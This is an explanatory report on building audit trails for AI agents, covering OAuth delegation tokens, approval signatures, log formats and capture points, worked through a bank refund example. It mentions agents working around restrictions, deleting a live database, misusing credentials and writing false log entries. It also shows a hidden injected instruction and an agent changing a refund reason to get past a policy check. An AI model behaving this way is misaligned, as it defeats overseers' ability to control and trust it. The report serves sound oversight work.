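According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and reported it on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police. Faster reporting would have saved at most nine days, so reviewing the runs sooner could have shortened the delay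 more.

Anthropic's report also describes Claude submitting forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic says most of the incidents involved Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task. The company says the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that it is changing Claude's training to make them less likely.

### Which failures better logging would cure

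Better logging is the obvious remedy where a system failed to make an entry. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database describes a 2025 defect that reportedly let Microsoft 365 Copilot read files without leaving audit log entries. Better logging would also have helped with Horizon. If Fujitsu had logged every change under the name of the support worker who made it, a defendant's lawyer could have asked for a list of outside changes to the branch's account. But the lawyer would have needed access to the list, and the list would not have explained shortfalls caused by software bugs, which Fraser also found in Horizon.

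Better logs at Hugging Face might not have identified OpenAI much sooner. A well-behaved agent can attach its operator's name to each request, but these agents were using other people's credentials. OpenAI could more easily have kept the missing record, because the agents started on its network. If it had kept a searchable list of which evaluation had contacted which outside service, its staff could have checked the list on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, though someone would still have had to think of doing so.

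Anthropic had the same difficulty, as did OpenAI with its early warnings. More detailed logs could make it worse by giving reviewers more to read. These cases called for someone assigned to review the records promptly, with the authority to stop a run. Replit's customer instead needed an agent without permission to delete the live database, because even a perfect log would have recorded the deletion without preventing it.

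The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts are harder to deal with. Hashes and signatures don't help, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them. The best defence is a second record from a capture point (the place where a system observes an action) that the agent cannot reach. For the refund, the bank should take the amount from the payment system's own record, not from the first agent's report that the customer received $35.

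## How can a record show who acted and on whose authority?

The payment system's record can show that the customer received $35. It can show who was behind the payment only if someone passed that information along at the time, because investigators often cannot work out afterwards which delegation an action belonged to.

### Why one "user" field is not enough

Suppose employee 2208 requested the refund and employee 3140 approved it. The agents were two running copies with the names refund-agent-17 and policy-agent-03. A full record of the refund then needs three separate fields:

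| Step | Principal | Who or what acted | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | Employee 2208 | refund-agent-17 | – |
| Check the policy | Employee 2208 | policy-agent-03 | – |
| Prepare the payment | Employee 2208 | refund-agent-17 | – |
| Send the payment | Employee 2208 | Payment system | Employee 3140 |

With a single "user" field, the bank would have to choose one of these names. If it kept only the requester, an auditor could not check whether employees were approving their own requests. If it kept only the approver, the refund would look like employee 3140's idea. If it kept only the agent, the auditor wouldn't know whom to ask about the reason for the refund. European trading rules already require firms to record whether a person or an algorithm made an investment decision.

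### How an employee delegates to an agent

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, for example when someone lets a scheduling app read their calendar. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to use it for agents. For the refund it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends employee 2208 to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The employee logs in and sees what access the agent wants, such as looking up accounts and preparing refunds.
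2. The employee agrees, and the server sends the agent a one-time code.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for a token that names both the employee and the agent.
4. The agent presents the token to the payment system, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions.
5. The payment system logs the employee, the agent and the action.

The agent never receives the employee's password. Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials either, because a malicious document could cause the model to reveal them. The software around the model attaches the token instead.

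### The "act" claim

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to put both names in a token. Their specification, RFC 8693, dates from 2020 and comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A token for the refund could contain these claims, or labelled pieces of information:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
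  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796479500,
  "scope": "refund:prepare",
  "sub": "employee-2208",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-17" }
}
```

The first four lines give the server that issued the token, the system it is for, the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the permission. The subject, "sub", is the employee whose authority the agent is using. The actor, "act", is the agent.

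When refund-agent-17 hands over the policy check, policy-agent-03 needs a token of its own. It sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and the server issues a new one:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://policy.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796479500,
  "scope": "policy:read",
  "sub": "employee-2208",
  "act": {
    "sub": "policy-agent-03",
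    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner actor acted earlier. An auditor who finds the policy check in a log can therefore trace it back through refund-agent-17 to employee 2208.

The policy system may consider only the employee and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as informational only. To block requests that had passed through a suspect agent, the bank would need the authorization server to refuse to issue the token.

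The exchange has two weaknesses that matter to an auditor. The software can leave proof of the agent's identity out of the request, in which case the server can issue only an impersonation token. The new token is also largely independent of the old one. If the bank cancels the employee's grant at 14:00, policy-agent-03's token may keep working until it expires, unless the bank has built a way to cancel it too.

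### What impersonation leaves out

Deleting the "act" line from the first token would turn it into an impersonation token, which names only employee 2208. Such a token can still expire quickly and allow only refunds, so an agent could do less damage with it than with the employee's password. But it is no better than a password for the audit trail, because both identify only the employee.

Agents that operate a web browser can cause the same problem without any token exchange. South notes that these agents bypass the controls companies built for programs that connect directly to each other. If the agent clicks buttons in a window where the employee is already logged in, the payment system receives those clicks as part of the employee's session. The bank would need to give the agent a separate login or keep it out of the browser.

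### Telling other systems what the agent can do

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a signed delegation credential. An outside service could use the credential to check that it was dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represented a particular person, and that this person had permitted the action. The credential could also describe the agent's limitations.

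In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full file, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had a record of the agent's limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

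Tobin South also led the OpenID Foundation paper, published nine months later, on how far existing standards can support this kind of delegation. South concludes that OAuth works well when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present, but may fall short when agents work across organisations or for long periods without the user. A refund inside one bank is therefore close to the case OAuth handles well.

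### Which name should the agent have?

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different claim, "client_id", which identifies the registered application. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that "client_id" often fails to identify what acted, because several agents can share one registration. McGuinness keeps "client_id" for the application and uses "act" for the agent. The "act" entry can also include a label such as "ai_agent", so that a reader of the log can tell whether refund-agent-17 is an AI system or a script.

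McGuinness's approach looks better for a bank that runs forty copies of its refund agent. The bank could register every copy as a separate application, but that would take a lot of administration for copies that may run for only a few minutes. Either way, each copy needs its own identifier.

Even a unique identifier may reveal little about the model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out that SPIFFE, a common system for identifying running software, can show which container is running but not which model, so someone could swap the model without changing the identifier. The paper proposes adding a hash of the model to the agent's identity. A bank that rents its model from a provider usually can't compute that hash, so it would have to record the version the provider reports.

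### What standards bodies have adopted

NIST has so far mostly asked questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks for comments on how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to link the agent's actions to human authorisation. It lists OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards that a demonstration project might use. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk, reports more than 600 responses and still describes the project as planned.

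The IETF is further along, though much of its work is in drafts that may change. Its *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed 46 related proposals in mid-June 2026, many of them about agents. Most came from individuals and had no formal standing.

| Work | What it offers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The "act" claim | Published standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining | A way to get tokens from another organisation's server | Approved but not yet published (June) |
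| Transaction tokens | Tokens that work for only one transaction | Final comments in the working group (June) |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Advice on using existing standards for agents | Adopted by a working group (September) |
| McGuinness | Consistent use of "act" across token types | Individual draft (April) |
| NIST project | A working demonstration | Planned (November) |

The working group has since replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues with its own version. The new version's writers include staff of OpenAI and of AWS, Okta and Ping Identity, which all sell identity services. Their participation suggests that large providers would rather build on OAuth than invent something new, but it doesn't show that their products already issue tokens with both names.

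Other proposals have stalled. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed that users consent to a named agent, so the employee would agree to refund-agent-17 and not just to an application. A revision by Thilina and Dissanayaka expired as an individual draft in February 2026.

### Approvals that fit only one payment

None of these tokens includes employee 3140, who approved the refund. The permission "refund:prepare" also doesn't mention $35 or the customer. To prove that employee 3140 approved this particular payment, the bank can have the employee's phone sign its details. The phone first computes a hash *h* and then a signature *s*:

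*h* = Hash(request 4471, customer's account, $35.00, March overdraft fee, expires 14:30)

*s* = Sign(employee 3140's secret key, *h*)

The payment system recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to send. It then uses the employee's public key to check whether *s* is a valid signature for that hash. The check fails if an agent has changed the amount or tries to use the approval for the customer's April fee.

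The details have to include everything that matters. Without the account number, an agent could send the $35 to someone else under the same approval. Both systems also need to format the details identically, because "35" and "35.00" produce different hashes.

A signature alone doesn't stop the payment system from paying twice, because an exact copy of the payment passes the same check. The system therefore has to mark request 4471 as used and reject it the next time.

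The approver also has to see what they are signing. A faulty or compromised approval screen could show $35 while sending the phone a hash for $350 to sign. It is safer for the phone to receive the details, display them and compute the hash itself.

Kasselman and colleagues say that the authorization server must issue a grant that other systems can verify, and that a click on an agent's own confirmation screen is not enough. The server can ask for approval through a notification on the person's phone. They note that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task, which is when employee 3140 gets involved.

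After the approval, the server could issue a transaction token that fixes the amount, so the token can't be reused for a different payment. But the server signs the token, so an administrator who controlled the server could invent an approval. That would be much harder if the only signing key were on the employee's phone. The server's signature is probably enough for a $35 refund, but the approver's own signature seems worth the extra effort for a $2 million transfer.

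### Stolen keys and tokens

Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A thief who copies one from a log file can send requests that the payment system will record under the names of employee 2208 and refund-agent-17. Systems should therefore log a token's identifier or hash, never the full token.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly, and describe ways for an agent to sign each request with a secret key. A stolen credential is then useless without the key, and special hardware can make the key harder to copy. They advise against permanent API keys, which are passwords for software, partly because these don't identify who is using them.

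These measures help less if an attacker controls the agent's computer, because the attacker can use the agent's own software to sign requests. After such a break-in, the bank should doubt every entry under the agent's name from the earliest time the attacker could have had access, unless an independent record supports it.

### Chains that cross organisations

If an outside company processes the bank's payments, its systems won't recognise "employee-2208". Identity chaining lets the agent exchange its token for a grant and present that grant to the other company's authorization server, which issues its own token. If that server doesn't need the employee's real name, the bank can send a pseudonym, provided it keeps the list linking the pseudonym to the employee for as long as it keeps the payment records.

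The payment company also has to decide how much of the chain to believe. McGuinness warns that the server issuing the latest token may not have verified the earlier actors in it, and may have just copied their names from the previous token. If the bank's server made a mistake about policy-agent-03, the payment company's server could repeat it under its own signature.

Other IETF drafts try to fix this. One would have each server sign a receipt for the actor it added, so recipients needn't rely only on the last server. A second would link proofs in a hash chain and check them against the actors' own keys. A third would let companies disclose only part of the chain. These proposals could make false histories easier to detect, but every company in the chain would still have to agree on whose keys to trust.

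Each step should also narrow the authority, or at least not widen it. An agent that can prepare refunds up to $50 should not be able to let another agent prepare refunds of $500. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a property of well-designed systems, but South found no clear mechanism for it when agents create sub-agents. The token exchange standard leaves the decision to the server that issues the new token, so an auditor needs to see the permissions at every step as well as the names.

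### Authority without a recent request

Suppose employee 2208 authorises the refund agent on Monday to handle fee complaints for a week. On Thursday, while the employee is on holiday, an email arrives and the agent prepares a refund. The token correctly names the employee as the source of the authority, but a reader could easily conclude that the employee asked for this refund.

Software that uses OAuth commonly acts for users who are away, because a refresh token lets it obtain new access tokens without them. The record should therefore identify the original grant, its date and what started the particular run, such as an employee's message, an incoming email, a timer or another agent.

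Some agents don't act for any particular employee. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an agent can obtain authorisation for itself, in which case the token names no user. This is more accurate than using the name of whoever originally set the agent up. The bank then needs a separate register that shows which team is responsible for the agent.

### Authority is not the same as intent

A customer's complaint might contain an instruction, hidden in white text, for the agent to refund every fee since 2019 to a different account. If the agent obeys, it uses a genuine token with the employee's authority. Every name in the chain is correct, even though the employee didn't want the refunds. Keeping the token away from the language model doesn't prevent this, because the surrounding software attaches the token to whatever request the model makes.

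Surapani and colleagues call this a case of the "confused deputy", in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program into misusing its own. They recommend tracking where the text that prompted an action came from, as well as who passed authority to whom. With both, an auditor could see that the instruction came from the complaint and not from employee 2208.

Intent can also get lost without an attacker. South contrasts clicking a button, which is a fairly clear instruction, with giving an agent a scanned invoice and a spoken request. "Sort out this customer's fees" could mean one refund or five. Someone or something has to turn those words into permissions, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that step out of their draft. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions but don't answer. The bank can at least keep the employee's original words with the grant,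 so an auditor can compare them with what the agent did.

In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose combining delegation with evidence of the user's consent. A signed approval of the exact payment is stronger evidence of intent than a general permission, but people don't always read what they approve. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. The bank should therefore record both when each request appeared on the approver's screen and when they approved it. If employee 3140 approved forty refunds in one minute, an auditor has good reason to doubt that the employee read them.

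## What should the record of an action contain?

The refund auditor needs more than a record that correctly names both employees and both agents. If the entry for refund-agent-17 shows only that it called the payment tool, the auditor can't tell how much it tried to send, to which account, or whether the tool accepted the request. Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into five dimensions, each with two measures of how well a record performs.

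| Dimension | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (what happened?) | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary details present for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage (in what context?) | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals | Total size of the unrecorded phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability (was it allowed?) | Share of rules that an auditor can check from the record | Time from a breach until the record is enough to reveal it |
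| Responsibility attribution (who was responsible?) | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity (can the record be trusted?) | Strength of protection, on four levels | Time it takes to verify the record |

The measures in the first row are easy to confuse. Suppose the refund involves eight relevant actions, and an auditor needs five details about each. A log that lists all eight actions but gives only the tool and the time for each has 100% coverage and 40% of the details. A log that fully describes only four of the actions has 50% coverage and all the details for those four.

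Phases similarly need two measures, because two logs could each cover 90% of an agent's phases even if one missed a single step and the other missed a thousand.

The attribution measures trace the chain back from whoever carried out the action towards the principal, stopping at the first gap. For the policy check, the full chain is policy-agent-03, refund-agent-17, employee 2208. If the record omits refund-agent-17, the recovered chain has length one, even if the employee's name is there. This makes sense if the auditor is looking for the hand-off that went wrong, but seems harsh if the auditor only wants to know who asked for the refund.

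An organisation then sets thresholds for seven of the ten measures, and a system that meets them all counts as auditable. The other three (time to reveal a breach, chain length and verification time) only describe how good the audit is or how much effort it takes. Nian and colleagues don't say how high the thresholds should be. For payments, anything below full coverage is risky, because a 95% threshold would let one action in twenty go unrecorded, and a dishonest employee would try to make theirs one of the unrecorded ones.

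The researchers have not yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system, but they tested their own tool, Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis records the tool, arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But it identifies only the immediate executor and the session, and captures little of the delegation chain behind them. Recording most of the details at the moment of action therefore adds little delay, but attribution is harder.

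### How one missing field makes rules uncheckable

Suppose the bank requires prior approval for refunds above $25. To check whether a payment complied, an auditor needs the amount, a link to the approval, and the times of both the approval and the payment. Call these required fields *F*, and call the fields that the bank actually recorded *R*:

*F* = {amount, approval link, approval time, payment time}

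*R* = {amount, approval link, payment time}

Nian and colleagues say that a rule is decidable only if *R* includes everything in *F*. Here the approval time is missing, so the auditor can establish that someone approved the refund but not that they did so before the bank paid it. The result is "undecidable", a third outcome alongside "complied" and "violated". Adding more entries with the same fields would not change this result.

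Without the approval time, the auditor also can't check whether an approval had expired, whether the approver was on duty, or whether anyone approved forty refunds in a minute.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It is also slightly too strong. A $20 refund complies with the rule no matter when it was approved, because the rule doesn't apply to it. The auditor needs the approval time only for refunds above $25, although those are the ones the rule was written for. Recording the approval time for some refunds doesn't help the auditor judge the others.

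Before building its log, the bank should list the fields that each rule depends on, because no later analysis can recover a detail that no system kept. This works only for rules that a machine can check. Nian and colleagues leave rules such as "treat customers fairly" for future research.

### Two proposed formats

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording an agent's action in a single entry, with eight fields that follow it from proposal to effect. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) spreads an action over several short records, such as a decision, a tool call and the tool's response. The table compares the Flight Recorder's fields with the closest equivalents in the August revision of Sharif's draft.

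| Flight Recorder field | What it holds | Closest equivalent in Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Mandatory action type and details, with tool arguments only as a hash |
| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Mandatory outcome, such as "denied"; optional policy reference and reasons |
| Human approval | Whether a person approved, who, when, and what the screen showed | Optional "human override", with a pseudonym or role, a reason and the agent's original action |
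| Execution | The exact command or request that ran | Tool name and a hash of the arguments |
| Effects | The response, error or change that resulted | Mandatory outcome and a hash of the tool's response |
| Context provenance | Sources the agent used, earlier tool outputs, and whether it was in a test or live environment | Optional hash of the input |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and add-ons | Mandatory agent version; optional model name and tool version |
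| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, its earlier log entry and the scope of authority | Separate delegation record, with the receiving agent and a hash of the task |

The Flight Recorder gives an investigator more information, particularly about what the agent had read and what the approver saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that in real use the approval should carry a signature tied to the specific action. But their code field doesn't list the model version, so a bank would have to add it. Sharif's draft has an optional field for the model's name.

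Sharif's mandatory fields mostly identify the record, the agent and the session, and link each record to the one before. The "trust level" field describes how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, on a five-step scale from another of Sharif's proposals. A bank that uses OAuth would have to translate its checks into that scale.

Agent Audit Trail is not a standard. Sharif submitted the first version to the IETF in March 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone can do, and no IETF group had adopted it. The August revision is marked "work in progress" and expires in February 2027. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) compares another competing format with seven others, including Sharif's. A bank that chose one of these formats now might have to convert its records later, so it should make sure it can export every field.

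### Recording the decision before the action

The August revision adds a mandatory field for whether the system wrote a record before, during or after the action. Sharif made the change after developers pointed out that a log written entirely after the action could meet the first version's requirements without showing that any check had come before it. When a system that EU law classes as high-risk makes a payment, the draft now requires one record of the authorisation before the payment and expects another of the outcome afterwards.

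This distinction is useful, but the field doesn't prove when the record was made. Faulty software could write "before" on a record that it made a minute after the payment, and a reader would need an independent timestamp to notice.

The revision also uses one field, "outcome", for two different things. In a record written after a payment, "success" means that the payment went through, but in one written beforehand it means only that the system authorised it. An auditor who counted payments by their "success" records could count the same payment twice, or include one that failed after authorisation. Separate fields for the decision and the result would avoid this.

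### When people are optional

Agent Audit Trail requires an agent's name in every record, but a person's name is optional. Sharif illustrates the format with an agent that transfers £500. The six records show that an outside request started the session and that the agent screened the transfer for sanctions and approved it. They don't show which person or company wanted the money sent. The amount appears only in an optional field for an action's estimated cost. The recipient's details would be in the arguments, which the record stores only as a hash.

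The optional "human override" field is for cases where someone intervened in or overrode what the agent was doing, so it doesn't cover employee 3140, who approved the refund as proposed. An "escalation" record can show that the agent referred the refund to employee 3140, but the draft defines no record for the employee's answer. The draft also recommends using a pseudonym or a role instead of the person's name. A pseudonym unique to each employee would show whether someone had approved their own request, but a role such as "supervisor" would not.

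The Flight Recorder handles approval better, but none of its eight fields identifies the person who made the original request. "Intent" means the action the model proposed, which may differ from what employee 2208 wanted. The delegation field covers requests from other agents.

Sahu's format has an optional field with room for one agent and one user. The refund involves two users, so a bank would need to extend the format to put both employees in the same record.

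*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to treating people and agents alike. Its sample records label each actor as a user or an agent and name whoever the actor was working for. A user's approval gets its own record, which lists the user as the actor, the permissions before and after, and the approval as the reason for the change. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was permitted to do at any moment. This too is an individual draft, and the field names are placeholders.

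A format for mixed activity could build on that idea with a few requirements for every record:

- The actor has an identifier and a type, such as person, agent or fixed software.
- The record names the principal and points to the grant of authority.
- A request, an approval or a refusal by a person is an action with its own record, not a note on an agent's record.
- The decision to allow an action and the result of the action are separate.
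- The record identifies the system that wrote it, which may differ from the actor.

The same format should work when no agent is involved. If employee 2208 enters a refund by hand, the bank will want to compare it with the refunds that agents prepared. The remaining details can differ. An agent's record needs to show the versions of its software and model, while an approver's record needs to show what was on their screen.

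### The refund as linked records

With those requirements, the main records of the refund could look like this. They all carry the request number, 4471.

| Record | Time | Actor | Acting for | What happened | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 13:56 | Person: employee 2208 | The bank | Asked refund-agent-17 to refund the March overdraft fee and let it prepare refunds until 14:05 | Customer's complaint |
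| 2. Delegation | 13:57 | Agent: refund-agent-17 | Employee 2208 | Gave policy-agent-03 permission to read the refund policy and check this case | Record 1 |
| 3. Blocked attempt | 13:58 | Agent: refund-agent-17 | Employee 2208 | Proposed $35.00 with the reason "bank error"; the gateway refused because there was no incident number | Record 1 |
| 4. Approval | 14:02 | Person: employee 3140 | The bank | Saw $35.00, the customer's account and the reason "goodwill", and approved | Record 3, as a second attempt |
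| 5. Payment | 14:03 | Fixed software: payment system | Employee 2208 | Sent $35.00 to the customer's account | Record 4 |

A complete trail would also include the account lookup, the second agent's answer and the preparation of the second attempt. But these five records are enough to check the rule about prior approval. The amount was above $25, employee 3140 approved it a minute before the payment, and a different employee had made the request.

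They also show that the reason for the refund changed between attempts, which a log of successful actions would have hidden. The gateway refused the refund when the reason given was "bank error", and the refund went through when the reason was changed to "goodwill". The agent may have corrected a mistake, or it may have picked a reason that needed no incident number. Nian and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent changes an email after a policy check blocks it. A log of the final email alone can't show whether the agent was getting around the check. The bank's auditor would first look for the record of the second attempt to see whether refund-agent-17 or employee 2208 had changed the reason.

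Written out in full, the record of the blocked attempt might contain:

```
{
  "record_id": "4471-3",
  "request_id": "4471",
  "time": "2026-12-05T13:58:12Z",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent-17" },
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "model": "version reported by provider",
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "person", "id": "employee-2208" },
  "authority": "4471-1",
  "proposed_action": {
    "tool": "prepare_refund",
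    "account": "customer-account-8812",
    "amount": "35.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason": "bank error"
  },
  "policy": "refund-policy-12",
  "decision": "denied",
  "decision_reason": "no incident number",
  "result": "not executed",
  "recorded_by": "payment-gateway"
}
```

The policy version matters because the bank may change its rules before the audit. If version 13 no longer requires an incident number, an auditor who had only the current policy would wonder why the gateway refused the refund.

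No single system could write all five records reliably. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part. The screen where the employee works would record the request, and the service that carries out an action would record what it received. They acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

### Do separate fields make records easier to search?

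An investigator can search a plain log for words, but a structured log, which has separate fields, allows more exact questions, such as "which refunds did rule 12 block?" Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the two on simulated incidents, including one in which a document containing a malicious instruction led to a destructive action. They searched the plain log for matching text and the structured log by field, and measured precision, the share of results that were correct.

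| Question | Text matches | Correct matches | Precision of text search | Precision of field search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which safety check evaluated the action? | 79 | 1 | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| Did another agent delegate the action? | 13 | 1 | 0.077 | 1.0 |

The text search for delegation found all 13 delegations in the log because each entry contained the word. The field search followed a link from the destructive action to the event that led to it. Text search failed completely at reconstructing the whole chain of events because the plain log didn't contain such links.

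These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The researchers planted the incidents and chose the questions themselves, and they ran the test only once. They compared their format with plain logs, not with the audit software that a large bank would already have. For safety checks, the text search used general terms such as "guardrail", while the field search used the exact name of a check. Searching the plain log for that name might have worked much better, if the log contained it.

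The advantage of links is easier to believe, because no choice of search term can recover a connection that nobody recorded.

### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

The proposals differ on whether an audit trail should include a model's written reasoning. The 2026 Singapore Consensus advises developers to log it, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out and record only the action the model proposed.

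They give three reasons: reasoning varies between providers and model versions, it may expose private information or trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The first reason is weak, because a bank can store customers' emails even though they vary too, and a saved copy of the reasoning doesn't change when the provider updates the model. The other two are more serious. For example, a refund agent's reasoning could repeat a customer's explanation of why they were short of money, which an auditor checking the payment doesn't need to read.

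Other formats fall in between. Sharif allows a hash of the reasoning, which is useful only if someone keeps the full text elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include reasoning only where the model exposes it. Some providers return only a summary or nothing, so the bank can't always record the full reasoning.

The case for keeping an agent's reasoning is that it can suggest why the agent acted. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' reasoning pointed to a different motive than their actions alone had suggested. For the refund, the reasoning might include a line such as "the incident number is missing, so use goodwill instead". An auditor would learn far more from that line than from two different reasons in two records.

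Research has shown that a language model's visible reasoning is incomplete and can omit things that influenced its actions. An innocent explanation in the reasoning therefore shouldn't clear the agent. If refund-agent-17 wrote that the customer had asked for a goodwill payment, the auditor should check the complaint.

The Flight Recorder's context field lists the agent's sources, which offers some of the same help without the reasoning. But an agent may read twenty documents before acting, and the list won't show which of them affected its choice.

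For a bank, the best compromise is probably to keep whatever reasoning the law and its contracts allow it to store, but outside the main audit trail. Fewer people should have access to the reasoning, and the bank could delete it sooner. The main record would link to it and label it as model-generated text. The bank should still be able to check its refund rules without the reasoning, because an agent could easily satisfy a rule that depends on its own explanation.

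## How can missing actions be detected?

A hash can reveal that someone changed the amount in a refund's record, but if refund-agent-17 sends another $35 by a route that no system records, there is nothing to hash. A log of 970 refunds passes the same cryptographic checks whether the bank paid 970 refunds or 1,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Flight Recorder, which protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that every event does.

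### Where to record an action

How much an auditor can find depends first on where the bank captures actions. The bank can choose from at least five capture points, and each misses different actions.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses | Who could switch it off or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent writes about its work, including its reasons | Anything the agent omits, gets wrong or makes up | The agent, or anyone who can influence its instructions |
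| A library in the agent's code | Calls through the functions that developers connected to it, often with full arguments | Calls by any other route, such as a script the agent writes and runs | The developers, or an agent that can change its own code or settings |
| A gateway between agents and tools | Every call that passes through it, including those it refuses | Calls that go around it, and what a tool does after receiving a call | The gateway's administrators, or anyone who gives an agent another route |
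| The operating system | Programs that start, files that they open and network connections that they make | What an action means, since encryption usually hides the amount and the customer | The machine's administrators, or an attacker with their privileges |
| The payment system | Every refund it sends, whoever asked for it | Attempts that never reached it, and the delegation behind a payment unless someone passes it along | The payment system's administrators |

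Recording actions close to the agent reveals more about why it acted, but the agent can avoid being recorded there more easily than at the payment system. Operating system records matter most for agents that write and run their own programs. A two-line script can contact the payment system without using the library that records the agent's actions, but the operating system can still record that the script started and opened a connection. If an outside company hosts the agent, the bank may not have access to that record.

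In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad allow a gateway to be a separate service, a program running beside the agent, or a library. A library gateway has the same weaknesses as other libraries because it runs inside the program it is supposed to watch. They treat any labels the agent supplies as untrusted hints and have the gateway work out the important fields itself, such as the authenticated user, the tool's address and the time.

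The bank should log refund activity at both the gateway and the payment system. The gateway's log would include the refused "bank error" attempt, which never reached the payment system, and the payment system's log would include any refund that went around the gateway. The two logs should have different administrators so that one person can't switch off both.

### Logging in the Model Context Protocol

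Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and software. MCP had a logging feature, but it was never an audit trail. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a server (the program that offers the tools) sends no log messages about a request unless the agent's side asks for them in that request. Even then, the server may send nothing, and the agent's side doesn't have to keep what it receives. The rules also ban personal identifying information from the messages, so they could hardly show which employee wanted a refund.

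The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its logging feature in the July 2026 release, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. They argued in their proposal that mature logging tools do the job better and that the feature burdened every client and server. They now direct developers to ordinary log output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. Auditors lose little by this, because MCP's Python toolkit already traces every message it handles with OpenTelemetry, without extra set-up.

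The same release makes gateways easier to build. Requests sent over the web must now name the method and tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message body. According to the Model Context Protocol's May 2026 release candidate, servers reject a request if its header and body don't match, so an agent can't label a refund as a balance check. But the amount and the account are still in the body, so a gateway that logs only headers would record that an agent called the refund tool, but not that it asked for $35.

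Other changes complicate counting. The release removed the protocol's session numbers, so a bank that used them to group an agent's calls now needs its own identifier, such as the request number. If a tool needs confirmation partway through a call, the server returns a question and the agent's side sends the original call again with the answer. A gateway that only counts calls would therefore count one refund twice.

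In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with better access control but faults it for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is slightly too strong on tracing, since the July release standardized the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers between systems. It is fair on logging, because none of these features requires anyone to keep a record. MCP's March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies were running into. According to MCP's August 2026 roadmap announcement, most of the work on companies' needs since then went into authorization. The announcement makes agent identity a priority but doesn't mention audit trails.

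### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

OpenTelemetry has common field names for AI systems so that tools from different companies can read each other's traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identifier, name and version, and the conversation it belongs to. For tool calls, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but leaves out the arguments and results unless the developer opts in, because they may be sensitive. A default trace of the refund could therefore lack the $35 amount and the account. The fields for a tool call also don't include the principal.

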